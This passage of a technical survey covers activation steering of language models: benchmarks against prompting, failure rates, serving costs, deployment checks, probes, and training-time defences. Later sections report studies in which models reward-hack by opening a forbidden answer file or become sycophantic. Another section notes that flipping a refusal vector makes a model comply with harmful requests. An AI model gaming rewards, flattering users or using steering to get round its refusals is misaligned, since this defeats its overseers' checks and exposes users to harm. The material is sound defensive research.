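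Some of this loss may be due to formatting, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. But they report that most answers without the tag were incoherent, and so would be useless to a customer anyway.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering faces a fundamental trade-off between control and quality, but they tested only the tool's default strength. A fairer comparison with prompting would lower the strength until both methods had the same behaviour score, then compare accuracy. The results do show that a team that accepts the default can lose a lot of accuracy, even with a model of 70 billion parameters, although the default might not be equally strong in the two models tested.

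### Comparing whole curves

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses its evaluation suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The suite varies the strength wherever a method allows this and plots the wanted effect against the side effects. The 500 target concepts come from a list of sparse-autoencoder features.

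A judge model scores how clearly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. For side effects, the suite uses eleven measures. They cover relevance to the user's request, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreaks and over-refusal. It combines them as

side effect = (1/11) Σ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the loss on measure j as a share of that measure's full range. A fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on a scale of 0 to 2 counts as 0.1.

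In both models, any activation steering method that brought out the concepts more strongly than the suite's best prompting method also caused more side effects. That prompting method has another language model write a short instruction for each concept. One steering method, A-PSR, which trains vectors for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token, beat it on the wanted effect. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

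A separate test in Gemma 2 2B shows how much the methods differ. The researchers chose one strength for each method by a score that combines concept expression, relevance and fluency. They then tested the methods in English and in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The three middle columns are changes on the 0 to 2 scales in English, and the last is the share of the improvement in the combined score that remained in the other languages:

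| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

DiffMean, the method closest to CAA, had a third of the effect of prompting and did more damage to relevance and fluency. Across the suite, trained methods generally had better trade-offs than untrained ones. But DiffMean needs less data than A-PSR and keeps a fairly large share of its effect with only a few examples.

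Steering usually brought out the concept about as strongly in other languages as in English, but the side effects tended to be worse. A team that checked only for the wanted behaviour could miss these side effects.

The overall ranking depends on choices Yang and colleagues made. They gave all eleven measures equal weight, although a hospital might care far more about knowledge than fluency. They used layer 20 in both models for every method that steers a single layer, but Raj's results suggest that the best layer varies with the model and behaviour. They also took their concepts from feature labels rather than a list of dispositions, but Bas and Novak found that steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits.

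### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering setting that works well on average can still fail on many individual requests. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 3 on 60 questions and lowers them by 2 on another 40. The average gain is 1, but steering has made the wanted answer less likely on 40% of the questions.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to analyse this variation input by input, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They traced part of it to the dataset rather than the model. Vectors also transferred less well to new settings when the model didn't normally show the behaviour, which is often when an operator most wants to steer.

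Bas and Novak report in *What Can We Actually Steer?* that Tan and colleagues found concepts for which the steering vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour, and that spurious biases accounted for much of the effect on individual inputs. For example, a vector that partly encodes a preference for the letter "A" will seem to work when "A" is the wanted answer and backfire when it is "B".

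*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 study as finding that steering failed on 30% to 50% of inputs. According to Braun, that study also found that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, so the failure rate for one behaviour may poorly predict the rate for another.

### Predicting failure before deployment

A team can partly predict which behaviours will be hard to steer from the examples it uses to make the vector. One sign is the agreement in direction between paired examples, mentioned earlier. In tests of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun found that steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended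 to work well or badly on the same behaviours. Rewording the examples is therefore unlikely to help much when a behaviour is hard to steer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

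SNR = ‖v‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here V⁺ adds up the variance of each number in the activations with the behaviour, and V⁻ does the same for activations without it. In the toy example with two numbers per activation, v was (2,0), so its squared length is 4. If each number has a variance of 0.5 within each group, V⁺ and V⁻ are both 1 and the SNR is 4/2 = 2. If each variance is 4 instead, V⁺ and V⁻ are both 8 and the SNR falls to 4/16 = 0.25. The groups then overlap so much that the difference between their averages describes few individual examples well.

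Steerability here means how much the model's preference for the wanted answer changes, on average, per unit of steering strength. Its correlation with SNR was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. The overall correlation accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability between datasets and layers, enough to help a team reject weak candidates before generating any steered text.

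Vector length may explain part of this correlation, because a longer vector has a higher SNR and also pushes harder per unit of strength. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, since Braun's measure of agreement doesn't depend on length and did almost as well. A more important limit is that Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions and predicted the average effect for each dataset. A team can't tell from a high SNR which requests will move the wrong way or whether the vector will work in free text.

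Azizi and colleagues look for the cause of failure in the vector itself. Along some directions, a slight change to the vector causes large swings in the model's output that differ between inputs. They call these sharp directions and find them by measuring curvature, or how quickly the effect of changing the vector itself changes. They then remove the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest ones:

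v′ = v − Σ (v·eᵢ) eᵢ

where each eᵢ is a sharp direction of length 1. This part accounts for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so even at 5% the new vector is just 2.5% shorter. Finding and removing it takes less than two minutes per layer on one GPU.

In free text, the corrected vectors did better than ordinary CAA vectors in all 25 conditions tested, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The difference was largest for refusal. Qwen2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. An ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusal reduced this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the corrected vectors raised it to 88–98%.

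These improvements are promising, but the comparison may overstate them. The researchers made each CAA vector from only 20 pairs of examples, while many other studies use hundreds. Vectors made from fewer pairs tend to be noisier, so cleaning can improve them more. For sycophancy, the correction reduced the damage that steering did to honesty but did not make the model more honest than it was without steering.

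The evidence that sharp directions specifically cause reversals is weaker. Steering along these directions alone led to failures on 53% to 100% of inputs, but steering along random directions also led to failures on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. An input counted as a failure if the unwanted first word was more likely than the wanted one, which can happen even when steering has moved the model the right way.

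None of these methods can reliably predict which individual requests will go wrong. A team can use agreement and SNR to choose candidates, but it then has to compare steered and unsteered answers to realistic requests, counting the reversals as well as measuring the average gain. If it finds no reversals in 300 representative requests, it can be about 95% confident that the true reversal rate is below 1%.

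## Running steering in a live service

Anyone who runs a model can steer it, because steering requires access only to the activations and the code that computes them. A company that hosts an open model on its own machines has both. A customer who uses a model through an API exchanges only text with it, and can steer it only if the provider offers a way to do so. Steering adds almost no computation, but it interferes with the techniques that make serving fast, which is a larger problem for the operator.

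### The cost of one addition

Steering one layer of a dense model with 8 billion weights adds about 0.00005% to the computation per token, if the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. The steering takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, or about 8,200 operations. The model itself needs roughly 16 billion, because a dense model uses all its weights for every token and needs about two operations per weight. A low-rank edit, which uses small matrices instead of a single vector, still adds only about 0.003% at one layer, according to *On representation steering*.

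Measured slowdowns are much larger, because arithmetic accounts for only part of the time needed to produce a token. A GPU generates each token through many short operations, and *Foundry* (2026) explains that launching them one by one from the CPU can take a significant share of the total time. Serving software therefore records the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it with a single launch. The recording has fixed shapes and memory addresses, so ordinary Python code can't run at layer 13 during a replay.

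*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that builds steering into the recorded graph of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with this system increased the time per token by 1.2%, compared with 154% for NNsight and 443% for TransformerLens, two research tools that launch each operation separately. Across nine methods that read or change activations, and four models with up to 123 billion parameters, the system reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%.

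Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured a higher cost with their own extension of vLLM. They steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second it produced than without steering:

| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 10.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
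| One vector at every layer | 21.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at every layer | 34.4% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

The model is very small, so steering probably takes up a larger share of its running time than it would in a bigger model. A later version of EasySteer can place a single fixed vector inside the CUDA graph, and Blum and colleagues found that its overhead was comparable to that of their own method. More complex steering still has to run between pieces of the graph, which cut throughput by up to 39%. EasySteer's fast mode doesn't support conditional steering, so the method that best protects harmless requests can also be slower to serve. Blum and colleagues avoid this by running the condition test inside the graph.

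### Batches, caches and draft models

A busy engine stacks tokens from many requests into one table, with a row for each token, and runs the whole table through the model. One request may need a warmth vector while the next needs none, so the engine has to add the right vector to each row:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + bᵢαᵢvᵢ

where i is the row, and bᵢ is 1 if the operator wants to steer that request and 0 otherwise. Suppose a new prompt fills rows 1 to 500, and row 501 holds the latest token of another customer's answer. To steer only that answer, the engine sets b to 1 for row 501 and 0 for the rest. The rows change at the next step, so the engine must work out the values again. Blum and colleagues keep these values in a fixed place in memory, which lets them change without a new graph. An error here would steer the wrong customer's answer, so a team should test batches that mix steered and unsteered requests.

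Steering also interferes with prompt caching. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, which attention uses later. If another request starts with the same text, the engine can reuse those results. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, this works only when the start of the prompt is exactly the same. Steering the prompt changes the results in the layers after the vector, so matching text is no longer enough for reuse. With three vectors at three strengths each, a service would need ten versions of the same system prompt's results, counting the unsteered one. The system that Blum and colleagues built can't yet steer requests differently if they share a cached prompt.

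CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, so steered and unsteered requests can still share the prompt's cached results. But steering only the answer may be much less effective, as it was in the honesty experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. Caching can also interfere with the tests used for conditional steering. The model doesn't recompute activations for cached tokens, so a test that averages activations over the whole prompt would miss those tokens unless the engine had saved their activations. vLLM-Omni's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026), a proposal from a related project, describes prompt caching as effectively unavailable for services that need activations as inputs or outputs.

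Many services also use a small draft model to speed up generation. It proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Under the standard checking rule, the final text follows the main model's probabilities, so an unsteered draft model doesn't weaken the steering. It does propose more tokens that the steered model rejects. If the main model accepts each token independently with probability p, and the draft model proposes k tokens at a time, each check produces an average of

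(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

tokens. With four proposals, a drop in p from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces this from 3.4 tokens to 2.3, or by almost a third. Steering the draft model as well might recover some of the speed, but it would need its own vector because its activations are different.

Quantisation, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits, is less of an obstacle to steering. The instructions for *cvector-generator*, a llama.cpp tool for making steering vectors, include an example that adds a vector at layers 10 to 31 of a Llama 3 model with 4-bit weights. But rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so a team should make and test the vector on the quantised model it plans to serve.

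### Support in serving software

vLLM doesn't itself let operators change activations, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in adds this ability to vLLM's normal server. A settings file gives the steering method, strength, layers and vector, and an individual request can override them. The plug-in keeps CUDA graphs on by default, and they describe the slowdown as small. Another package, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, also accepts a vector with each request.

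SGLang, another serving engine, supports plug-ins that insert code before, after or around any function, so developers can use them to add steering. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes how the engine can also stop a CUDA graph, run an incompatible operation and then resume the graph. EasySteer's losses suggest that a team should measure how much these breaks slow the service before relying on them. Blum and colleagues expect no fundamental difficulty in moving their system to SGLang.

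llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has built-in support for steering vectors but makes them awkward to adjust. In llama.cpp's *llama-server hot swapping cvectors via API* (2024), a user who steers creative writing with a set of sliders reports having to restart the server and reload the model after every change. This feature request was still open in May 2026.

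Teams that write their own serving code can add a vector through a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer does. PyTorch supports hooks in compiled models if developers install them before compiling and don't alter them afterwards. If the hook reads the steering strength from memory, developers can change that number later without altering the hook.

### Updates, logs and rollback

After every model update, a team should remake its vectors and repeat the tests, since Sinii and colleagues found that vectors made for one model can reduce accuracy even in a closely related one. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how much work this took at Ramp, a financial technology company. Ramp's experimental tool, Steer, lets people talk to a model steered towards any concept they choose.

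The first version used Qwen2.5 7B, which sometimes switched to Mandarin when Ramp steered it strongly towards a concept such as pizza. Steering strengths that worked for one concept failed on others. Ramp then moved to Gemma 3 27B, where the old strengths were far too high. To find new settings, the team tried eight sets of layers at five strengths, with four concepts and eight prompts, and had a language model judge all 1,280 outputs.

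Steering five layers spread through the model produced no unusable outputs even at the highest strength, 0.75, while steering 38 layers at a strength of 0.35 made 73% of outputs unusable. But each combination of layers and strength had only 32 outputs, so zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, and an operator with customers would need a much larger test.

The service should log enough to reproduce each answer: the versions of the model, software and vector, the layer and strength, and whether a condition triggered the steering. It should also check that the vector took effect. In 2024, the notes for *Creative Writing Control Vectors* warned that llama.cpp could silently load only the first of several incompatible vector files. A team can catch such errors by running a few fixed prompts after each restart and comparing the token probabilities with saved ones.

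Rollback is quick if the software can turn steering off without restarting. Blum and colleagues could turn it off in microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and about a minute for larger models such as Qwen3 32B. During a restart, the service answers no requests and loses the cached results of those in progress. After rollback, the operator must still discard any cached results from steered prompts, and earlier steered answers in a conversation can still influence the model's next reply.

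The steering control also needs protection from misuse. Anyone who can reverse the sign of a refusal vector can make the model comply with harmful requests, and so can anyone who can upload their own vector. A provider that wants to let customers adjust tone should therefore offer a short list of approved vectors, each with a fixed range of strengths. These vectors still need safety tests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that CAA vectors consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded.

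Xu and colleagues also recommend telling users about any change to the model's behaviour. Shared systems carry a further risk if the memory of different add-ons isn't strictly separated. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need this separation, which their prototype lacks.

### Whether newer models resist steering

More capable models may be harder to steer, according to the 2026 blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. The author argues that a weak vector will have little effect because the model recovers and gives its normal answer, while a strong one will make the text incoherent. If better models recover from stronger vectors, the usable range of strengths could shrink to nothing. The post cites evidence that Llama 3.3 70B can recover from steering, and that models can weakly detect steering, an ability that further training can easily improve.

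The author also ran a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. They asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and tried to steer the model to answer "owl". The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. At each steering strength, they measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model solved five simple Python problems. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, about a planet and the capital of Australia, showed the same trend in the three smaller models that the author tested.

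This is weak evidence that larger models resist steering in general, because a vector made from one pair of words is noisy and five programming problems are too few to measure capability loss well. The author suspects that the larger models recalled the fact more robustly, using components in more layers, and that steering towards a specific false fact is unusually hard. If so, the result reflects how the models recall facts and doesn't show that a model noticed the vector or tried to resist it.

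Results for tone and reasoning style are more encouraging. Larger models tolerated stronger steering in Braun and colleagues' tests, and Vitenko's vector worked in a model with 235 billion parameters. In a comment on the post, another researcher reports no clear decline with size in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. That researcher's method, however, acts on the weights instead of adding a vector to activations.

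These results don't rule out stronger resistance in future models. Operators can watch for it by measuring the range of usable steering strengths after each model update. If the range keeps shrinking for the same behaviour, even with newly made vectors, they should prepare another method before steering fails.

### Steering and probes in real services

The best-known public use of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let people talk to the steered model. It kept bringing up the bridge, often inappropriately. A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that the model often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded. The demonstration showed that a company could serve a steered model to the public, but it was meant to display the effect, not to improve an ordinary assistant.

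Other uses have been narrower. Goodfire's Ember let developers steer features in open models, and Ramp's Steer remained an experiment. The llama.cpp user with the sliders used steering for actual work, but on a model they ran themselves.

Model developers also examine activations before releasing a model. Blum and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) as examples of audits that use several such methods. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so testers could use steering to try to suppress that recognition. But steering a model in an audit is not evidence that the developer also steers its answers to customers.

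Probes have a clearer record in live services than steering does. Blum and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes to detect misuse in its public Gemini service. They also report that Anthropic has evaluated a series of increasingly sophisticated probes and classifiers on production traffic, reserving the more expensive checks for suspicious requests. If a second check costs 20% as much as an answer and runs on 1% of requests, it adds 0.2% to the average cost.

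A probe is also easier to add safely than a steering vector, because if the probe flags a harmless request, the service can run another check and still return the model's normal answer. But probes need maintenance too. Google's work on Gemini showed that a service may need different probes when the model starts receiving different kinds of input.

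## Deciding when to use steering

Steering competes with methods that are older and usually easier to set up. They differ mainly in what they change:

| Method | What it changes | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | Tone, format, rules, a few facts | User text can override it |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Lasting habits, new skills | Needs data, and can weaken safety training |
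| Retrieval | The documents in the prompt | Current or private facts | The search can miss the right document |
| Tools | Which program does the work | Exact calculation, live data | The model can pass on wrong inputs |
| Output filter | The finished reply | Blocking known kinds of harm | Can't make the model's own answer better |
| Steering | The activations | Dispositions, at adjustable strength | Adds little or no new knowledge |

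A tool is an ordinary program that the model can call, such as a calculator. Steering overlaps most with prompting, since both mainly bring out behaviour the model has already learned. For dispositions, the choice is therefore often between steering and prompting.

### Steering and prompting on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, steering methods could learn from 72 replies that contained it and 72 that didn't. Prompting used a short instruction that another language model had written for the concept.

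Each method had to bring the concept into answers to everyday instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), which the researchers combined as

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so an answer full of the concept but unrelated to the instruction gets zero. The researchers used half the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then tested it on the other half.

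They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a passage with the concept than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
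| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean (difference of averages) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored nearly four times as high as DiffMean, the method closest to CAA. Its score also rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the trained vector did slightly worse in the larger model.

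AxBench may be a harsh test for steering towards a disposition. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts come from sparse-autoencoder features, which are often very specific. Steering a model towards warmth is easier than getting it to mention a particular landmark in an answer about cooking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found that prompting still beat steering on AxBench, but that the paper's own steering method beat prompting on tests of personality, emotion and truthfulness in all three models.

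Better methods have also narrowed the gap on AxBench itself. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought feature steering close to the LoRA score by using labelled data to choose and name the features. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by copying what a prompt does inside the model. They found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas CAA pushes equally at every token it steers. Their method, A-PSR, which also did well in the tests by Yang and colleagues, therefore sets the push at each layer from the activation itself:

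h′ = h + α · max(w·h + b, 0) · v

A-PSR trains w, b and v so that the steered activations match those from successful prompts. On layer 20 concepts, it scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting in the 2B model, and 1.120 against 1.075 in the 9B model. The 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

The same study suggests that simple vectors are also less effective than prompting at changing dispositions when both produce equally coherent answers. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as prompted ones. Trait scores out of 100 were 29 to 35 for the usual difference of averages, 72 to 96 for prompting and 84 to 96 for A-PSR. Bas and Novak found steering slightly ahead on personality traits, but they did not match coherence in this way.

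A-PSR still has drawbacks. With it, Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of formatting instructions, compared with 86% with prompting. This is partly because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and A-PSR learns only one vector per type of instruction. AxBench also doesn't measure knowledge or safety, so its scores leave out some of the side effects that Yang and colleagues counted. A-PSR also learns from successful examples of the behaviour, which usually come from a prompt, so a team that can train it often already has a prompt that works.

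### Six questions to ask in order

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Does the model already show the behaviour under some prompt? The team should try several wordings, with and without examples, and sample each many times, because a single attempt can easily miss a rare behaviour. If the behaviour does appear, prompting or steering may make it more frequent. If it never appears, the team probably needs retrieval, a tool or fine-tuning.
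2. Does a prompt achieve it reliably? If so, the team should use the prompt and stop here. It needs to check this on realistic requests, including long conversations. If the prompt works often but not often enough, adding a weak vector to it is the next thing to try, since Braun and colleagues found that the combination needs less strength.
3. Can the team reach the activations? Customers of an ordinary API can't, so their choices are better prompts, filters or any fine-tuning the provider offers. A team that hosts its own model can go on, after checking that its serving software supports the kind of steering it wants.
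4. How much harm does one failure cause? An occasional curt reply does little damage, so a better average may be enough. If a single failure could injure someone, every reply needs a separate check by a filter, a program or a person, with steering as an extra layer at most.
5. Will users try to defeat it? If they might, the team has to attack the steered model with jailbreaks, including new ones written for that model. It should be especially wary of steering against over-refusal, which made jailbreaks more successful in every combination that Goyal and Daumé tested.
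6. What capability loss is acceptable? The team should set the limit before it chooses a strength. If no useful strength fits the limit, it can try conditional steering or a better vector. If that fails too, it should return to prompting or fine-tuning.

Suppose a service gets 1,000 dangerous requests a month and answers 5% of them. If steering lowers that rate to 2%, harmful answers fall from 50 to 20. An output filter that catches 90% of those 20 leaves 2. This assumes the filter misses harmful answers at random, but a jailbreak that disguises the answer as fiction might get past both the model and the filter.

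### An acceptance test

A vector that gets through these questions still has to pass a test, with the pass marks written down in advance:

1. Freeze the model version, vector, layers, strength and system prompt. Any later change means starting again.
2. Collect free-text answers to new requests from four versions of the service: unchanged, with the best prompt, with steering, and with both. People should score a sample without knowing which version wrote it, to check the judge model.
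3. Run the service's own tasks at full length, in every language it supports. Count answers that moved the wrong way as well as the average change.
4. Run a safety suite with the vector switched on. It should include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, jailbreaks, and questions from users who are upset or hold false beliefs.
5. Keep steering only if it beats the best prompt by enough to justify the upkeep.
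6. Release it to a small share of traffic, while a comparison group gets the prompted version.
7. Turn it off automatically if a chosen measure crosses a fixed line.

The threshold in the last step should be far enough from normal variation to avoid constant false alarms. If a service normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, a batch of 5,000 will produce about 100 refusals. Only about one in 500 such batches would produce 130 or more by chance, so 130 is a reasonable threshold. If steering raised the true rate to 3%, a batch would reach that threshold about 95% of the time.

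Some failures are too rare or too serious for a statistical trigger. One confirmed case of dangerous medical advice that the unsteered model would not have given should be enough reason to switch the vector off while the team investigates.

### A health-information assistant

Imagine a charity that runs a health-information assistant on an open model it hosts itself. Users complain that it is curt. It sometimes answers dangerous requests, misses recent warnings about drug interactions and gets doses wrong. Each problem needs a different main method:

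| Need | Main method | Possible role for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone | Prompting | A weak warmth vector if the prompt falls short |
| Steadier refusal of dangerous requests | Safety-trained model, clear rules and filters | Conditional steering as an extra layer |
| Current drug-interaction facts | Retrieval | None |
| Correct dose arithmetic | Calculator tool | None |

To set the tone, the charity should first ask for gentleness in the system prompt. Suppose raters find 88% of the prompted answers gentle enough and the charity wants 95%. A weak warmth vector might close the gap, and an occasional curt answer would do little harm. But the vector could also make the assistant too agreeable, so the charity should test it with worried users who state something false, such as that antibiotics cure flu. If the assistant accepts more of these statements with the vector than without it,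 the charity should use only the prompt.

Refusal is harder because dangerous and ordinary questions can look alike. A parent may ask how much of a painkiller is too much for a child, and someone planning self-harm may ask almost the same thing. A refusal vector that is always on could block the parent, who may need the answer urgently. Clear rules, a classifier on requests and replies, and a crisis response written by clinicians give the charity separate controls that it can inspect. Conditional steering could make refusals more consistent, but only if it passes the jailbreak tests and still lets the parent get help.

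A steering vector made last month can't contain a warning issued this week. Retrieval can find the warning in a maintained drug database and show its date. If the search finds nothing, the assistant should say so and suggest asking a pharmacist, because a missing entry doesn't prove that two drugs are safe together.

When a dose has to be calculated, the model should extract the numbers and a program should do the arithmetic. If a prescription says 15 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 18 kg, the dose is 270 mg. If the liquid contains 120 mg in every 5 ml, the child needs 11.25 ml. The program can also reject impossible weights and doses above the product's maximum. Steering the model towards step-by-step reasoning would be a poor substitute, because the models that He and colleagues steered this way still got many school mathematics problems wrong.

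If the charity does use a warmth vector, it can leave the vector off while the model reads the database entry and prepares the calculation, then switch it on for the reply. A final check should confirm that the drug names and numbers in the reply match the database and the calculator's output.

### Using the direction as a probe

A direction that steers badly can still be useful for detection. On AxBench, DiffMean had the best detection score but one of the weaker steering scores, and the gap was even larger for the direction from a linear probe. Detection only requires that activations with and without the concept differ along the direction, while steering also requires later layers to produce the right text when activations are shifted along it. The charity could therefore try flagging dangerous requests with a refusal direction that failed its steering test.

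Reading activations is worthwhile only if it reveals something that a simpler check would miss. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes probes that detected reward hacking (earning a reward by an unintended shortcut) almost perfectly. But the shortcut was copying a value from the prompt, which a quick search of the model's output also found.

The same direction can be used both to detect a behaviour and to steer the model away from it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that probes made from differences between average activations easily detected reward hacking, and that steering with such directions reduced it. Vectors from coding tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language. The paper nevertheless recommends several layers of defence, in both training and deployment.

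### Preventative steering during fine-tuning

When fine-tuning itself causes an unwanted trait, a developer can steer during training and remove the vector afterwards. Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, adds the vector for the unwanted trait:

h′ = h + αe

where e might be a vector for evil behaviour. Adding the trait you want to avoid seems backwards, but it changes what the weights have to learn. Suppose the training examples call for 3 units of the trait. If the vector supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that unit remains when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 4, the weights may learn to push back by 1, leaving the model with less of the trait than before. Real training is less tidy, but *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the vector removes the incentive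 to strengthen the trait. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the vectors that work are typically ones that bring out the trait in ordinary steering, so a team can test candidates before training.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested preventative steering in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned small open models on bad code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, all of which can cause wider misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Preventative steering with an evil vector stopped this misbehaviour in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, and the models' replies stayed coherent.

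Steering the model towards evil during training also interfered with learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning a harmless task. This is probably because the model writes its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and a model steered towards evil may produce few worth rewarding. The best method overall in the tests was to mix safety examples into the training data, choosing those to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did.

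*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested another alternative, which uses a small set of added weights instead of a vector to bring out the unwanted trait during training. One version kept about as much of the wanted behaviour as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. Preventative steering is not yet common in production training, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It best suits a team that fine-tunes on data it can't fully clean, already has a good vector for the trait it wants to prevent, and can compare steering with adding safety data.

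### Training with a probe's score

A developer can also use the direction to decide which answers to reward in training. Goodfire had earlier used probe scores as rewards to reduce hallucination. Its *Features as Rewards* reports that this worked without unintended effects and that the probe could still be used as a monitor.

In November 2026, the company published a broader set of tests. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5 9B on a number puzzle. The target number was in a file that the model had instructions not to open, but opening it made the puzzle easy. They measured how strongly each attempt activated a direction for cheating and subtracted this from the reward:

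r′ = r − λs

Here s is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeds the average of 32 attempts, and λ is at most 0.4. When λ is 0.4, a correct attempt with s = 1.5 has its reward reduced from 1 to 0.4. Another with s = −0.5 has its reward raised from 0.9 to 1.1, so training favours the second attempt.

Ordinary training raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The adjusted rewards almost eliminated it, and the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles without the file. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which the researchers had not used in training:

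| Model | Opened the chess file | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| Training with the cheating score | at most 0.4% | 48–71% |

The solutions to the number puzzle that didn't open the file were not entirely free of shortcuts. The target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt, so the model could learn that pattern instead. Opening a file also leaves a record, but the baselines didn't include a direct penalty for opening one. One baseline discarded the attempts that opened the file, and it worked in only one of three runs.

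A second experiment dealt with sycophancy from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic, yet the training made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected. Filtering the data barely helped. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction when it judged one reply better than another:

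loss = original loss + λ · average of ν²

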